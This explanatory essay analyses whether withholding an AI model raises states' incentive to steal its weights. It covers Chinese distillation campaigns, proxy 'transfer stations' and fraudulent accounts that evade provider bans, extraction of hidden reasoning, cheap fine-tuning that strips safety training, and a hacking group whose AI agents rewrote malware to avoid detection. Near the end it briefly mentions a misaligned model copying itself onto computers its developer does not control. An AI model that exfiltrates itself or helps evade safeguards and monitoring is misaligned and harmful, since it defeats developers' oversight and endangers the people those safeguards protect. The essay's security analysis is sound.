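# How closing access to an AI model changes the value of stealing it

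## In what ways can a state obtain a foreign AI model?

Large AI models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini are commercial products that governments now also treat as strategic assets. The company that trains a model can publish it for anyone to download, sell access to it over the internet, share it with a few chosen organisations, or keep it in-house. A foreign government that wants the model's abilities has different options in each case. American officials worry mainly about China, and most of the public evidence concerns American developers and Chinese firms.

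One argument holds that a developer who turns customers away may make its model a better target for spies, because a state that can buy part of what the model offers has less to gain by stealing the rest.

### Weights, APIs and distillation

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that turn an input into an output. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026), who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, said the file containing a leading model's weights is probably several terabytes, which makes it difficult but possible to smuggle out of a company. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run and modify the model. A thief avoids the need for a research team, months of work, and training spending that Toner puts at tens or hundreds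 of millions of dollars.

Most customers use the model through an application programming interface (API), a paid connection that sends their requests to the provider's computers, where the model runs, and returns the answers. They never receive the file containing the model's weights. The provider can also monitor the traffic, refuse a request or close an account.

Some developers publish their models' weights instead, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can take the weights back once they are released, and that users can remove safeguards much more easily from a model they have downloaded than from one behind an API.

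Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It doesn't require the stronger model's weights, so a customer with an API account can do it.

### The routes, and which of them withholding closes

A state can obtain a foreign AI model through three kinds of channel. An open channel is access that the provider permits. A grey channel is use of a released service that breaks its terms, for instance through a proxy that hides the customer's location. Covert channels are break-ins, insiders and stolen credentials.

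| Route | What the state gets | Channel | If the developer withholds the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading published weights | The whole model, to run and alter | Open | Closed |
| Use as a customer | Answers, one request at a time | Open, or grey where the provider bars the customer | Closed, unless someone misuses a partner's account |
| Distillation | A student model with some of the teacher's skill | Open if the provider allows it, otherwise grey | Closed, with the same exception |
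| Hiring staff | Know-how | Open, unless the recruits bring documents | Survives |
| Stealing algorithmic secrets | Methods for building a similar model | Covert | Survives |
| Recruiting insiders | Documents, passwords, possibly the weights | Covert | Survives |
| Stealing the weights | The whole model, to run and alter | Covert | Survives |

Whether customer use counts as open or grey depends on the customer, and for Chinese AI companies it is often already grey. The joint NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes a market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", which Chinese firms use to get around American providers' regional restrictions. So when an American company puts a model on general sale, China mostly gains a grey channel that the company has already tried to close.

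Distillation can also be legitimate or illicit. Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and OpenAI sells business customers tools for distilling its models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, uses the term "adversarial distillation" only for large-scale extraction through unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction. The paper also notes that developers have spent heavily on guarding their weights against spies and insiders, and that distillation bypasses those defences because it doesn't require the weights.

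Hiring fits the scheme loosely, because a developer lacks a good way to stop its researchers from taking their knowledge to a competitor, rather than actually permitting it. That knowledge can be valuable, especially when it includes algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that a company uses to design and train its models. These secrets may be only a few sentences long, or even one, as Toner notes, and they often move between companies and countries when people who know them change jobs.

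The law gives a developer limited help here. In June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a trade-secret suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against OpenAI. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, the judge found that xAI's complaint did not plausibly allege that OpenAI had knowingly acquired or used secrets brought over by former xAI employees. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* describes a different kind of case, in which OpenAI alleged in October 2026 that a former employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product to Apple. The claim is untested, and the dispute is between two American companies. But if it is true, keeping the product off the market did not protect it from someone who already had the files.

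Covert routes have had mixed success, and Toner lists several cases. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, who had copied a lot of confidential material while working at Google, much of it about the company's AI chips. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to the leading American developers, so a developer's secrets can leak from firms it doesn't control.

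Stolen logins can help with any of these routes. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that a China-aligned group impersonated an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to obtain the passwords of AI policy experts. Policy experts don't hold model weights, so the episode is better evidence of interest in American AI than of an ability to take a model.

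Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025.

### Degrees of withholding

A withheld model is one that ordinary customers cannot use. A developer may let only its own staff use the model. Bengio and colleagues call this "fully closed" and give Google's Flamingo as an example. Or the developer may share the model with chosen partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Bengio and colleagues' scale of access runs from fully closed models, through apps and APIs, to free download, but has no step for partner-only access.

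If a developer keeps a model inside the company, a rival is left with the methods in the last four rows of the table. Sharing the model with partners adds people, accounts and passwords outside the company that a rival might exploit. A spy who uses a partner's login can query the model but doesn't get its weights. A customer of a released model has roughly the same access, though the spy's is covert and probably smaller in volume. The spy could in principle distill the model through that account, but bulk querying is easier to spot among a few known users than among millions of strangers.

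Once a model goes on general sale, a state can again use it as a customer and distill it, but can download it only if the developer publishes the weights. Developers have sold most of the leading American models for years without publishing their weights.

### Is distillation theft?

American officials often describe distillation as theft. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign actors in a memorandum of trying to "steal American AI" by distillation, as Ticong (2026) reports in *White House Says China-Linked Actors Tried to 'Steal American AI'*. The Washington Examiner covered the same memorandum under the headline *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the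 bill would have the executive branch identify those behind "model extraction attacks", publish their names and consider sanctions. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

The fullest case against the word comes from a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*. A distiller never downloads the weights or the source code, so the question is what intellectual property it could be taking. Sokhansanj goes through the candidates:

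- **Copyright** protects things like software code, which distillation cannot copy. It doesn't protect a model's answers either, unless a human author contributed enough to them.
- **Patents** cover inventions, and collecting answers doesn't by itself put a patented method to use. The AI companies haven't claimed that it does.
- **Trade secrets** exist only where the owner makes reasonable efforts at secrecy, and anyone with an account can see ordinary answers.

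The AI companies' best reply is a trade secrets argument. Distillation through thousands of coordinated accounts can reveal more about a model than any one customer would learn. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a precedent of sorts, a federal appeals court let a claim go ahead over the mass scraping of insurance quotes that were individually public. Sokhansanj regards that case as the outer limit of the law, because it involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code.

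Sokhansanj concedes that the answer would change if distillers were obtaining what developers hide, such as a model's full private reasoning, but saw no evidence of that in July 2026. This is the weakest part of the commentary. CNAS had already written in June that carefully built prompts can make American models reveal their hidden reasoning, and in September the NSA, CISA and FBI listed the extraction of reasoning among the Chinese firms' tactics. If the extracted text includes reasoning that a developer took steps to conceal, the trade-secret claim is stronger under Sokhansanj's test. Toner suggests that a distiller who recreates a competitor's training data might also count as having acquired a trade secret by improper means.

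Distillers often break the provider's terms of service. That is a breach of contract, but calling every such breach theft would make the term too broad. Sokhansanj thinks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, is a better legal tool. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaking a website's terms is generally not enough to violate the Act; users must have entered a part of the system that was closed to them. A company that opens accounts under false names after the provider has cut it off may well have done that. On this view, the offence is using a false identity to evade the ban, which is separate from training on the model's answers.

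No court had ruled on any of this as of July 2026, when Ruwitch (2026) interviewed legal experts for NPR in *Allegations of AI distillation spark debate about IP theft*. One of them, Anupam Chander of Georgetown, pointed out that AI companies have themselves argued that learning from other people's copyrighted work is fair use. China's Commerce Ministry also complains of double standards. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that the ministry describes distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the United States. The ministry has an interest in describing it that way, but the three American security agencies also call distillation legitimate and useful, and apply the word "malicious" only to how Chinese firms have done it.

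Whether distillation is called theft also affects the argument about withholding. A developer that closes its API ends distillation of that model. Anyone who counts distillation as theft would then have to say that theft had fallen, even if others were now trying harder to steal the model covertly. It is clearer to keep "theft" for the covert routes and to call distillation without permission a grey channel.

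### The argument in three premises

With the terms settled, the argument is short:

1. Releasing a model gives a rival state part of the value that it would get by stealing the model.
2. Withholding the model takes that part away.
3. The extra value that theft would bring therefore rises.

Releasing a model may give foreign developers very little, in which case withholding it would deprive them of little. The evidence is thin and experts disagree. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers, the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. But they infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is better evidence of how much the companies want the answers than of how much they gain from them. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Measuring its effect directly would mean training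 the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and CNAS acknowledges that outside analysts have nothing they would need to do this.

Withholding a model may also fail to deprive a rival of its benefits. The developer may still sell a slightly weaker model that is nearly as useful for distillation, or access may leak through a partner's account. The rival may also have been benefiting from something that withholding doesn't affect, such as hiring.

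How much closing access raises the value of stealing a model depends on the rival's other options and on what it could do with a stolen copy. If the rival's own models are as good, the foreign one is worth little to it, whether or not it is on sale. If the rival lacks the computers to run the model, the stolen weights are of little practical use. Theft already had some value while the model was on sale, because a stolen copy lets its holder work unobserved and remove the safeguards. Closing access adds only the value of what the rival could previously get as a customer.

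Even if all three premises hold, a model that becomes more valuable to steal will not necessarily be stolen more often. The frequency of theft also depends on how hard the model is to reach, the consequences of a failed attempt, and whether the state was already trying as hard as it could. No weight theft had been documented up to December 2025, but this is little help in distinguishing the effects of these factors, since a competent thief's success would also go undocumented. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks protecting weights from the most capable adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security, and warns that a successful theft could wipe out years of technological advantage. With that much to gain, a state might be trying to steal the weights whether or not the model is on sale.

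## How much of a released model can be obtained without breaking in?

A rival state can benefit from a released model in two ways. Its people can use the model for software, research or hacking foreign networks. Its AI companies can also distill the model by training their own models on its outputs. Direct use ends when the provider closes the account, but a model trained on the outputs keeps what it has learned. American officials talk mostly about distillation, although the evidence of direct use is clearer.

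### Putting the model to work

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacking group whose activity matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments link to Russian intelligence. The group used Claude to build its phishing tools, run commands on victims' computers and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software caught its malware, AI agents rewrote the code until it went undetected. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The hackers also stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it.

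The group did this with models from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines, which are on general sale. So a state can use an American model for serious espionage without breaking into the developer's network. But the developer still sets the terms of use. Anthropic noticed and disrupted the group, and it found no malicious hacking with Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which have extra safeguards against harmful cyber tasks.

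AI companies also benefit from simply using a rival's model. The NSA, CISA and FBI found that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for internal software work while it distilled Claude. If Claude helps MiniMax's engineers write and fix code faster, MiniMax gets better models sooner, even if none of Claude's answers end up in the training data. The agencies list this under distillation, but it's a separate benefit that would remain if a provider found a way to make its answers useless for training.

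Customers of an AI service reveal what they send to the company that runs it. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed Claude conversations between their own models and their users, some of which contained sensitive material from large multinational companies and state-affiliated users. Those users presumably expected a Chinese company to read their messages, but not an American one. A government that cares about secrecy would keep its most sensitive work off a foreign API, so customer access is least useful to it for that work.

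### The grey market

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives national security as the reason the company doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. China has its own controls on foreign AI services. The transfer stations get around both countries' controls and charge a fraction of the official price, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Access therefore remains cheap, although the American ban makes it illicit.

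CNAS found that the trade is well organised. Two free Chinese programs, One-API and New-API, handle login details, billing and switching between providers. Rented servers, many in Hong Kong and Singapore, disguise where requests come from. Sellers on Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese online marketplaces, offer access to anyone, and the leading Claude reseller has made more than 50,000 sales. One relay company, CloseAI, claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients and lists the cost of bans as an ordinary business expense.

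Providers have trouble stopping distillation because they rarely see all of it. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed distillation requests with unrelated traffic, and replaced each account Anthropic banned. Other requests bypass the developer. Amazon's cloud service, for example, offers Claude and promises customers not to share their inputs or the model's answers with the developer. Routing companies such as OpenRouter, which give programmers a single connection to many models, can send requests under their own identity instead of the customer's.

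Part of this grey market relies on theft. The Hacker News reports that proxy operators open accounts with stolen credit cards and use API keys taken from legitimate companies. Stolen keys belong with the covert channels, even though nobody has broken into the AI developer to get them. The public counts of exchanges combine those that involved theft with those that only violated the terms of service, so they overstate what a rival could get through such violations alone.

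### How distillation works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described a training method, knowledge distillation, in which a student learns to match the teacher's whole set of probabilities. In its simplest form, for a given stretch of text $x$, the student adjusts its weights to reduce

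$$-\sum_w p_T(w \mid x)\,\log p_S(w \mid x)$$

where the sum runs over every token $w$ in the vocabulary, and $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to it.

Suppose the text so far is "The bank raised its". The teacher might give "rates" 70%, "forecast" 10% and "giraffe" practically nothing. A student trained on these probabilities learns from this one example that "forecast" is reasonable and "giraffe" isn't. A customer using an API normally sees only the token the teacher picked, say "rates", so the student can only reduce $-\log p_S(w^*\mid x)$, where $w^*$ is that token, $x$ is the text so far and $p_S$ is the student's probability.

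For this reason, distillation in the technical sense isn't possible through an API, as Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He prefers to call today's practice "synthetic data". The restriction mainly slows the student's learning. If the teacher answered the same prompt many times, sampling its tokens according to its probabilities, the average of the second expression would equal the first. But the student needs far more answers to learn the same amount, which partly explains why volume matters so much in what follows.

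Developers train a model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. In post-training, the developer refines it through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates good solutions, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts hard problems and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. CNAS identifies four ways of using a stronger model in this process.

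The most obvious method is to have the teacher model write training examples. A developer that wants its own model, the student, to use software tools better can ask the teacher for thousands of tasks with worked solutions, then train the student to imitate them. The choice of prompts determines which skill the student learns. Anthropic gives the example of a request to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

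A distiller can also try to collect the teacher's reasoning. Modern models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and this text is valuable because it shows a student model how to reach the answer. Many American developers therefore hide it, but a distiller can still ask the model to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer, as Anthropic caught DeepSeek doing with Claude. The reconstruction may differ from what the model originally wrote, but it can still be good training material.

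Data cleaning is probably more common. The teacher model goes through a large set of existing text and removes duplicates, mistakes and junk. Lambert describes most distillation as benign work of this kind, in which a developer uses a lot of tokens to get a few good ones. Many models can do it, although one tends to be best at any given time. A rival that loses access to one model can therefore switch to another for this work without losing much.

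The teacher can also grade the student during reinforcement learning. A weak grader can check simple arithmetic, but it would sometimes reward bad work if the task were to translate an entire program into another language without breaking any of it. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. The savings are limited because the student still has to produce its own attempts. Lambert points out that producing them takes most of the computation in reinforcement learning, and that another model's attempts are no substitute.

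So distillation replaces some of the data and judgement that go into a model, but only a little of the computing. Withholding the best model would matter most for difficult examples and difficult grading, where the next-best teacher is noticeably worse.

### What the developers have counted

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of running about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and other technical data, in some cases to named researchers or senior staff. It released a new Claude model while it was still watching MiniMax's campaign, and MiniMax moved almost half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

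That speed is some of the best evidence that distillers care about having the newest teacher model, but it doesn't show how much the newer teacher improved MiniMax's model.

By September, Anthropic's figures were much higher. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, over nine times the entire February total. On the busiest day, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges, or roughly 850 each. Some of the increase may come from better detection, but Anthropic's new defences clearly hadn't closed the channel.

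CNAS reports that Google also found a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, without naming who ran it. OpenAI described a "maturing ecosystem" of Chinese distillers who changed their methods as OpenAI changed its protections. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) adds that OpenAI, like Anthropic, had blamed Chinese firms for large-scale distillation earlier in the year.

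Exchanges range from a single sentence to a long programming session, which makes them an awkward unit. Lambert guessed that each was 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gave 150 to 400 billion tokens for the February campaigns. The table applies the same guess to each campaign separately.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion | Anthropic, February 2026 |
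| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Alibaba | 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion | Anthropic, via The Jerusalem Post |
| Unnamed, against Google | 100,000 | 1 to 2.5 billion | Google, via CNAS |

For comparison, Lambert's team used 20 billion tokens for the supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3, an open model, and Lambert thinks ten times as much would have been reasonable. MiniMax's total is in that range. Alibaba's is far above it, though its exchanges may have been shorter than Lambert assumed, and no developer would keep every answer.

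CNAS makes a similar comparison and overstates it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune its R1 model, and CNAS says the February total, even divided among the three companies, exceeds this "by orders of magnitude". An equal share would be about 8 to 21 times R1's dataset, or roughly one order of magnitude. The shares were also far from equal, and DeepSeek's own exchanges total fewer tokens than the R1 dataset. Lambert thinks these exchanges were probably the work of a small team and would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

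All of these counts are incomplete. Anthropic can't see what DeepSeek asked GPT or Gemini, and it sees little of what customers do with Claude on other companies' clouds. Distillers can also buy old conversations from resellers, who save their customers' exchanges without telling them. The provider may then see only what look like ordinary customer requests.

### The September 2026 advisory

The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI is the American government's most detailed account of who distilled what. It names six companies and says they took "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from American models, starting by late 2024. SecureWorld gives the details for Z.AI.

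| Company | What it wanted the data for | Among the newest American models listed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its R1 and V3 models | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 |
| Moonshot | Its Kimi K2 and K3 models | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Alibaba | Its Qwen models | Claude 4, GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | Its M2 model | Claude Opus, Gemini 3 Pro |
| StepFun | Coding and agent functions in Step 4 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 |
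| Z.AI | Step-by-step reasoning | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 |

The full list also includes older and smaller models, as far back as GPT-3, and one model whose weights OpenAI gives away, GPT-oss-20b. Every model on the list was available to ordinary customers or free to download. It includes no withheld models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

The advisory lists no withheld models, as one would expect if withholding a model ends its distillation, but their absence proves little. The advisory is about distillation, so the agencies had no reason to list a model that someone had stolen outright, and they might not disclose a theft even if they knew of one. They can also list only what somebody noticed, and a spy with a partner's login might send too few requests to attract attention.

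Anthropic's account is a little less clear. It says that none of the misuse cases in its September report involved "Claude Fable or Mythos-class models", except for one case of distillation, and the report's overview doesn't name the model distilled. It was probably Fable 5, because that model was on public sale and the agencies accuse Moonshot of distilling it.

The advisory's dates are inconsistent, which weakens it as evidence. It says DeepSeek distilled the listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, both after that period and long after R1 first appeared. DeepSeek updated R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may mean later versions, but the two releases would still fall outside the stated period. The list may therefore not be an exact record of which models DeepSeek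 used to train which of its own.

The agencies also say that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld points out that this is an inference and that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction. But a state can benefit from its companies' distillation even if it didn't order it, because it can use the resulting models. For example, according to CNAS, a Chinese military unit for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on a system powered by DeepSeek. Chinese developers can also distill one another's models, so one company's gains can reach the others.

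### What the accused say

None of the three companies had replied to Anthropic's February accusations by the time TechInformed published its report. The Chinese government answered the September advisory within a day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, told reporters that China's progress in AI came from "self-reliance" and open cooperation, and urged the United States to stop "smearing China", according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026).

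This was a weak rebuttal. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, notes that Mao didn't address any of the claims about particular companies or dispute the account of how they routed their requests. Stan adds that, as far as anyone knew, the companies hadn't publicly done so either. That silence is mildly incriminating, but even a company that had broken no Chinese law would have little to gain from arguing with American intelligence agencies about its logs.

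Moonshot is a partial exception, because its staff had already disputed the claim about Kimi K3 in July. That month, K3 had become the first open model to top a public ranking for front-end web programming. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its new architecture. Moonshot says that its structural changes made K3 scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. Huang added that a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, gets as much out of 20 trillion tokens as other methods get out of 40 trillion.

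Huang has an obvious interest in saying so. Outsiders can examine an open model's architecture, but the weights don't come with a record of the training data, so Moonshot's openness doesn't settle the matter. A competitor's concession is more persuasive. 李 reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, criticized K3 for undermining the commercial returns on frontier models, yet accepted that distillation couldn't account for its performance.

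Another Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Anthropic released Fable 5 on 1 July and Moonshot launched K3 on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Xian's post and also reports that several AI experts called the American accusation "political" or "reckless" and complained that officials had shown no evidence for it.

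If the dates are right, Fable 5 can't have been the foundation of K3, because nobody pre-trains a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in two weeks. But the agencies' claim is narrower than the one Xian was mocking. They say that Moonshot took significant amounts of Fable 5 data and used it in training K3. A developer can add new examples at the end of post-training, and MiniMax needed only a day to redirect its traffic to a new Claude model. Two weeks would be a rush, but long enough to collect some data and fine-tune on it. Moonshot could also have spent months distilling earlier Claude models, which are on the agencies' list too.

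### How much does distillation contribute?

The NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and has given them significantly shorter timelines and lower costs. The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the value of the distilled data. As SecureWorld observes, they are using DeepSeek's own published figure against it. They haven't produced an estimate of their own.

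Lambert accepts that data on the scale of the February campaigns could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training, but doesn't consider it a crucial factor in what the Chinese companies can do. One reason is that reinforcement learning requires computing power, which a teacher model can't supply. Another is that distillation is harder than it sounds. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher's answers make a student model worse, for reasons that are difficult to predict. A company must already be good at training models to get much out of a teacher's answers. In testimony to the Senate, Toner also played down distillation as the main explanation for Chinese progress.

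Lambert was writing in February, before Alibaba's 151 million exchanges and the release of Fable 5. The larger volume weakens any suggestion that distillation matters little, but not the point about computing. If anything, it fits Lambert's other argument that Chinese companies use foreign APIs as a substitute for chips. They could generate synthetic data with their own models if they had the processors to spare, but getting into a banned API is much easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of processors and setting them up.

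CNAS argues that capable firms in a fiercely competitive market would be making a strange mistake if they distilled models and it wasn't worthwhile. This is sound, but it shows only that the data is worth more to the firms than it costs them. They may pay very little for it by using pooled subscriptions, discounted resellers and the occasional stolen credit card.

CNAS cites other evidence, none of it decisive. A researcher at Fudan University said that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that distillation is widespread. China also has fewer firms that supply expert-written training data, which suggests that its developers may be getting such data from American models instead. If so, the benefit of distillation is that they avoid paying human experts or making do with worse data. That could save them a lot of money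 and time, but it is worth a good deal less than the finished model.

There are hardly any controlled measurements of how much distillation improves a model. Epoch AI has tested some publicly available distilled models and found meaningful improvements on particular benchmarks, though CNAS describes this work as limited. These results don't show how much of a leading Chinese model's ability comes from American models' answers. Measuring that would require training the model with and without those answers, which outsiders can't do. Even with the right data, CNAS estimates that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

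Comparing American and Chinese models from the outside doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming and science tests than on tests of abstract reasoning. This could be because they learned from American models' answers, since programming skills may be easier to extract, or because Chinese companies concentrated on the skills that customers pay for. Lambert also thinks that Chinese developers' approach to these tests makes their models look a little closer than they are. When Michael Kratsios warned of cheap foreign copies in April, he claimed only that they "appear to match" American capabilities, in Axios' summary.

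The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Distillation could be a company's main source of post-training data and still account for only a modest part of how good its model is. That seems most likely on the evidence so far. Distilling a released model seems to give a company a real advantage in particular skills, especially ones it hasn't yet worked out how to train itself, but not an equivalent model.

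The advantage also wears off. In February, Lambert considered Claude Opus 4.6 unusually good at carrying out long tasks on its own, and therefore worth learning from, but expected other models to catch up within months. In mathematics, there were already plenty of good models to learn from. For a rival, most of the value of access to a particular model therefore comes before others match it. A developer that withholds a model during that period denies rivals access when it is most valuable, and may give away very little by releasing it a year later.

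Some of a withheld model's skill can still reach customers. Lambert notes that leading developers keep certain models for internal use and have them generate training data for the models they sell. A rival that distills a product trained this way learns indirectly from the withheld model, and the developer could prevent this only by making its own products worse.

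## What does stealing the weights give that access does not?

A thief who takes the weights gets the model's full capabilities and keeps them. A customer can lose access at any time, and someone who distills the model by training another on its outputs ends up with a weaker one.

The research organisation RAND (2024) studied how developers could protect their weights, which it regards as the most important thing to secure. To use a stolen model, a thief needs only the weights, chips to run it on, and its architecture, which is the plan of layers and connections that the weights fit into. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights because an engineer can memorise it. A thief might also be able to work it out from the weights.

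### What a thief gains over a customer

| Advantage of holding the weights | Can a customer get it? | Can a distiller get it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's full skill, at once | Mostly, within the provider's limits | In part |
| Use that the provider can't see or stop | No, though proxies hide who is asking | Yes, with a weaker model |
| Freedom from safeguards | Sometimes | Largely, with a weaker model |
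| Further training | A little, where the provider sells it | Yes, with a weaker model |
| A teacher to query without limit | No | No |

A government would probably value the secrecy of stolen weights most. Anthropic could watch the Russian-linked hackers who used Claude, and it disrupted them. With the weights, they could have done the same work on their own computers without Anthropic knowing. Customers can be hard to shut out. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that distillers replaced their banned accounts within hours. But the distillers' requests still went to a foreign company's computers, and a state that relies on such a service has to expect to lose it in a crisis, when it may need it most.

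Stealing the weights also lets a thief remove the model's safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this with further training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments that did so. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues needed only about a hundred training examples to do something similar. These are old models, but nobody has solved the problem since. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists resistance to such tampering as a research goal. Providers also screen customers' requests with separate systems, which a thief can leave out.

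A customer can sometimes remove safeguards too. Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own examples, and Zhan and colleagues used such a service to remove a closed model's safeguards. But the provider runs the training and can inspect the examples or withdraw the service. Safeguards are easier to avoid through distillation, because the original model's safeguards don't necessarily carry over to the model trained on its outputs.

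Developers partly withhold a model's dangerous skills even when they release it. Anthropic's extra safeguards on Claude Fable, for example, are meant to stop customers from using it for harmful hacking that it could otherwise do. A state that wants to use the model for such hacking has a reason to steal the weights even if it can buy an account.

With the weights, a state could also train the model on secret material, such as intercepted messages or the manuals for its weapons. To do this through a provider's fine-tuning service, it would have to hand the secrets to a foreign company. A state that distilled the model instead could train its copy on them in private, but would be starting from a weaker model.

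Stealing the weights would also make distillation more effective. Someone running the model can record the token probabilities and reasoning that an API normally hides, so a student model would learn more from each answer. The developer also couldn't stop the distillation by banning an account. A thief could use distillation to make a smaller version of the model that needs fewer chips.

### Why steal a model?

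Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, written in about an hour, discusses seven possible reasons. Two have little to do with states. A misaligned model might copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control, or activists might publish the weights because they believe AI should be open. Banerjee thinks a state would avoid publishing a stolen model because the theft would harm its diplomatic relations if discovered. The developer could prove the theft, for example by training the model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase and then testing the suspected copy with it.

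Banerjee expects a thief to fail at making money by selling access to the stolen model. A state such as Russia lacks the chips and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices, so customers would have no reason to switch. Selling access might work if the model wasn't already on sale and offered unusually good performance for its price. Even then, Banerjee assumes the developer would release its best model and undercut the thief, unless bureaucracy slowed the developer down.

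Keeping a model off the market directly raises the value of stealing it, because it leaves customers for a stolen copy. Banerjee's assumption about the developer's response is also less safe if the developer withheld the model because it was dangerous, since releasing it would defeat the purpose of withholding it. Sales are still a poor motive for a state, because they would reveal the theft and take up chips that the state could use for its own purposes.

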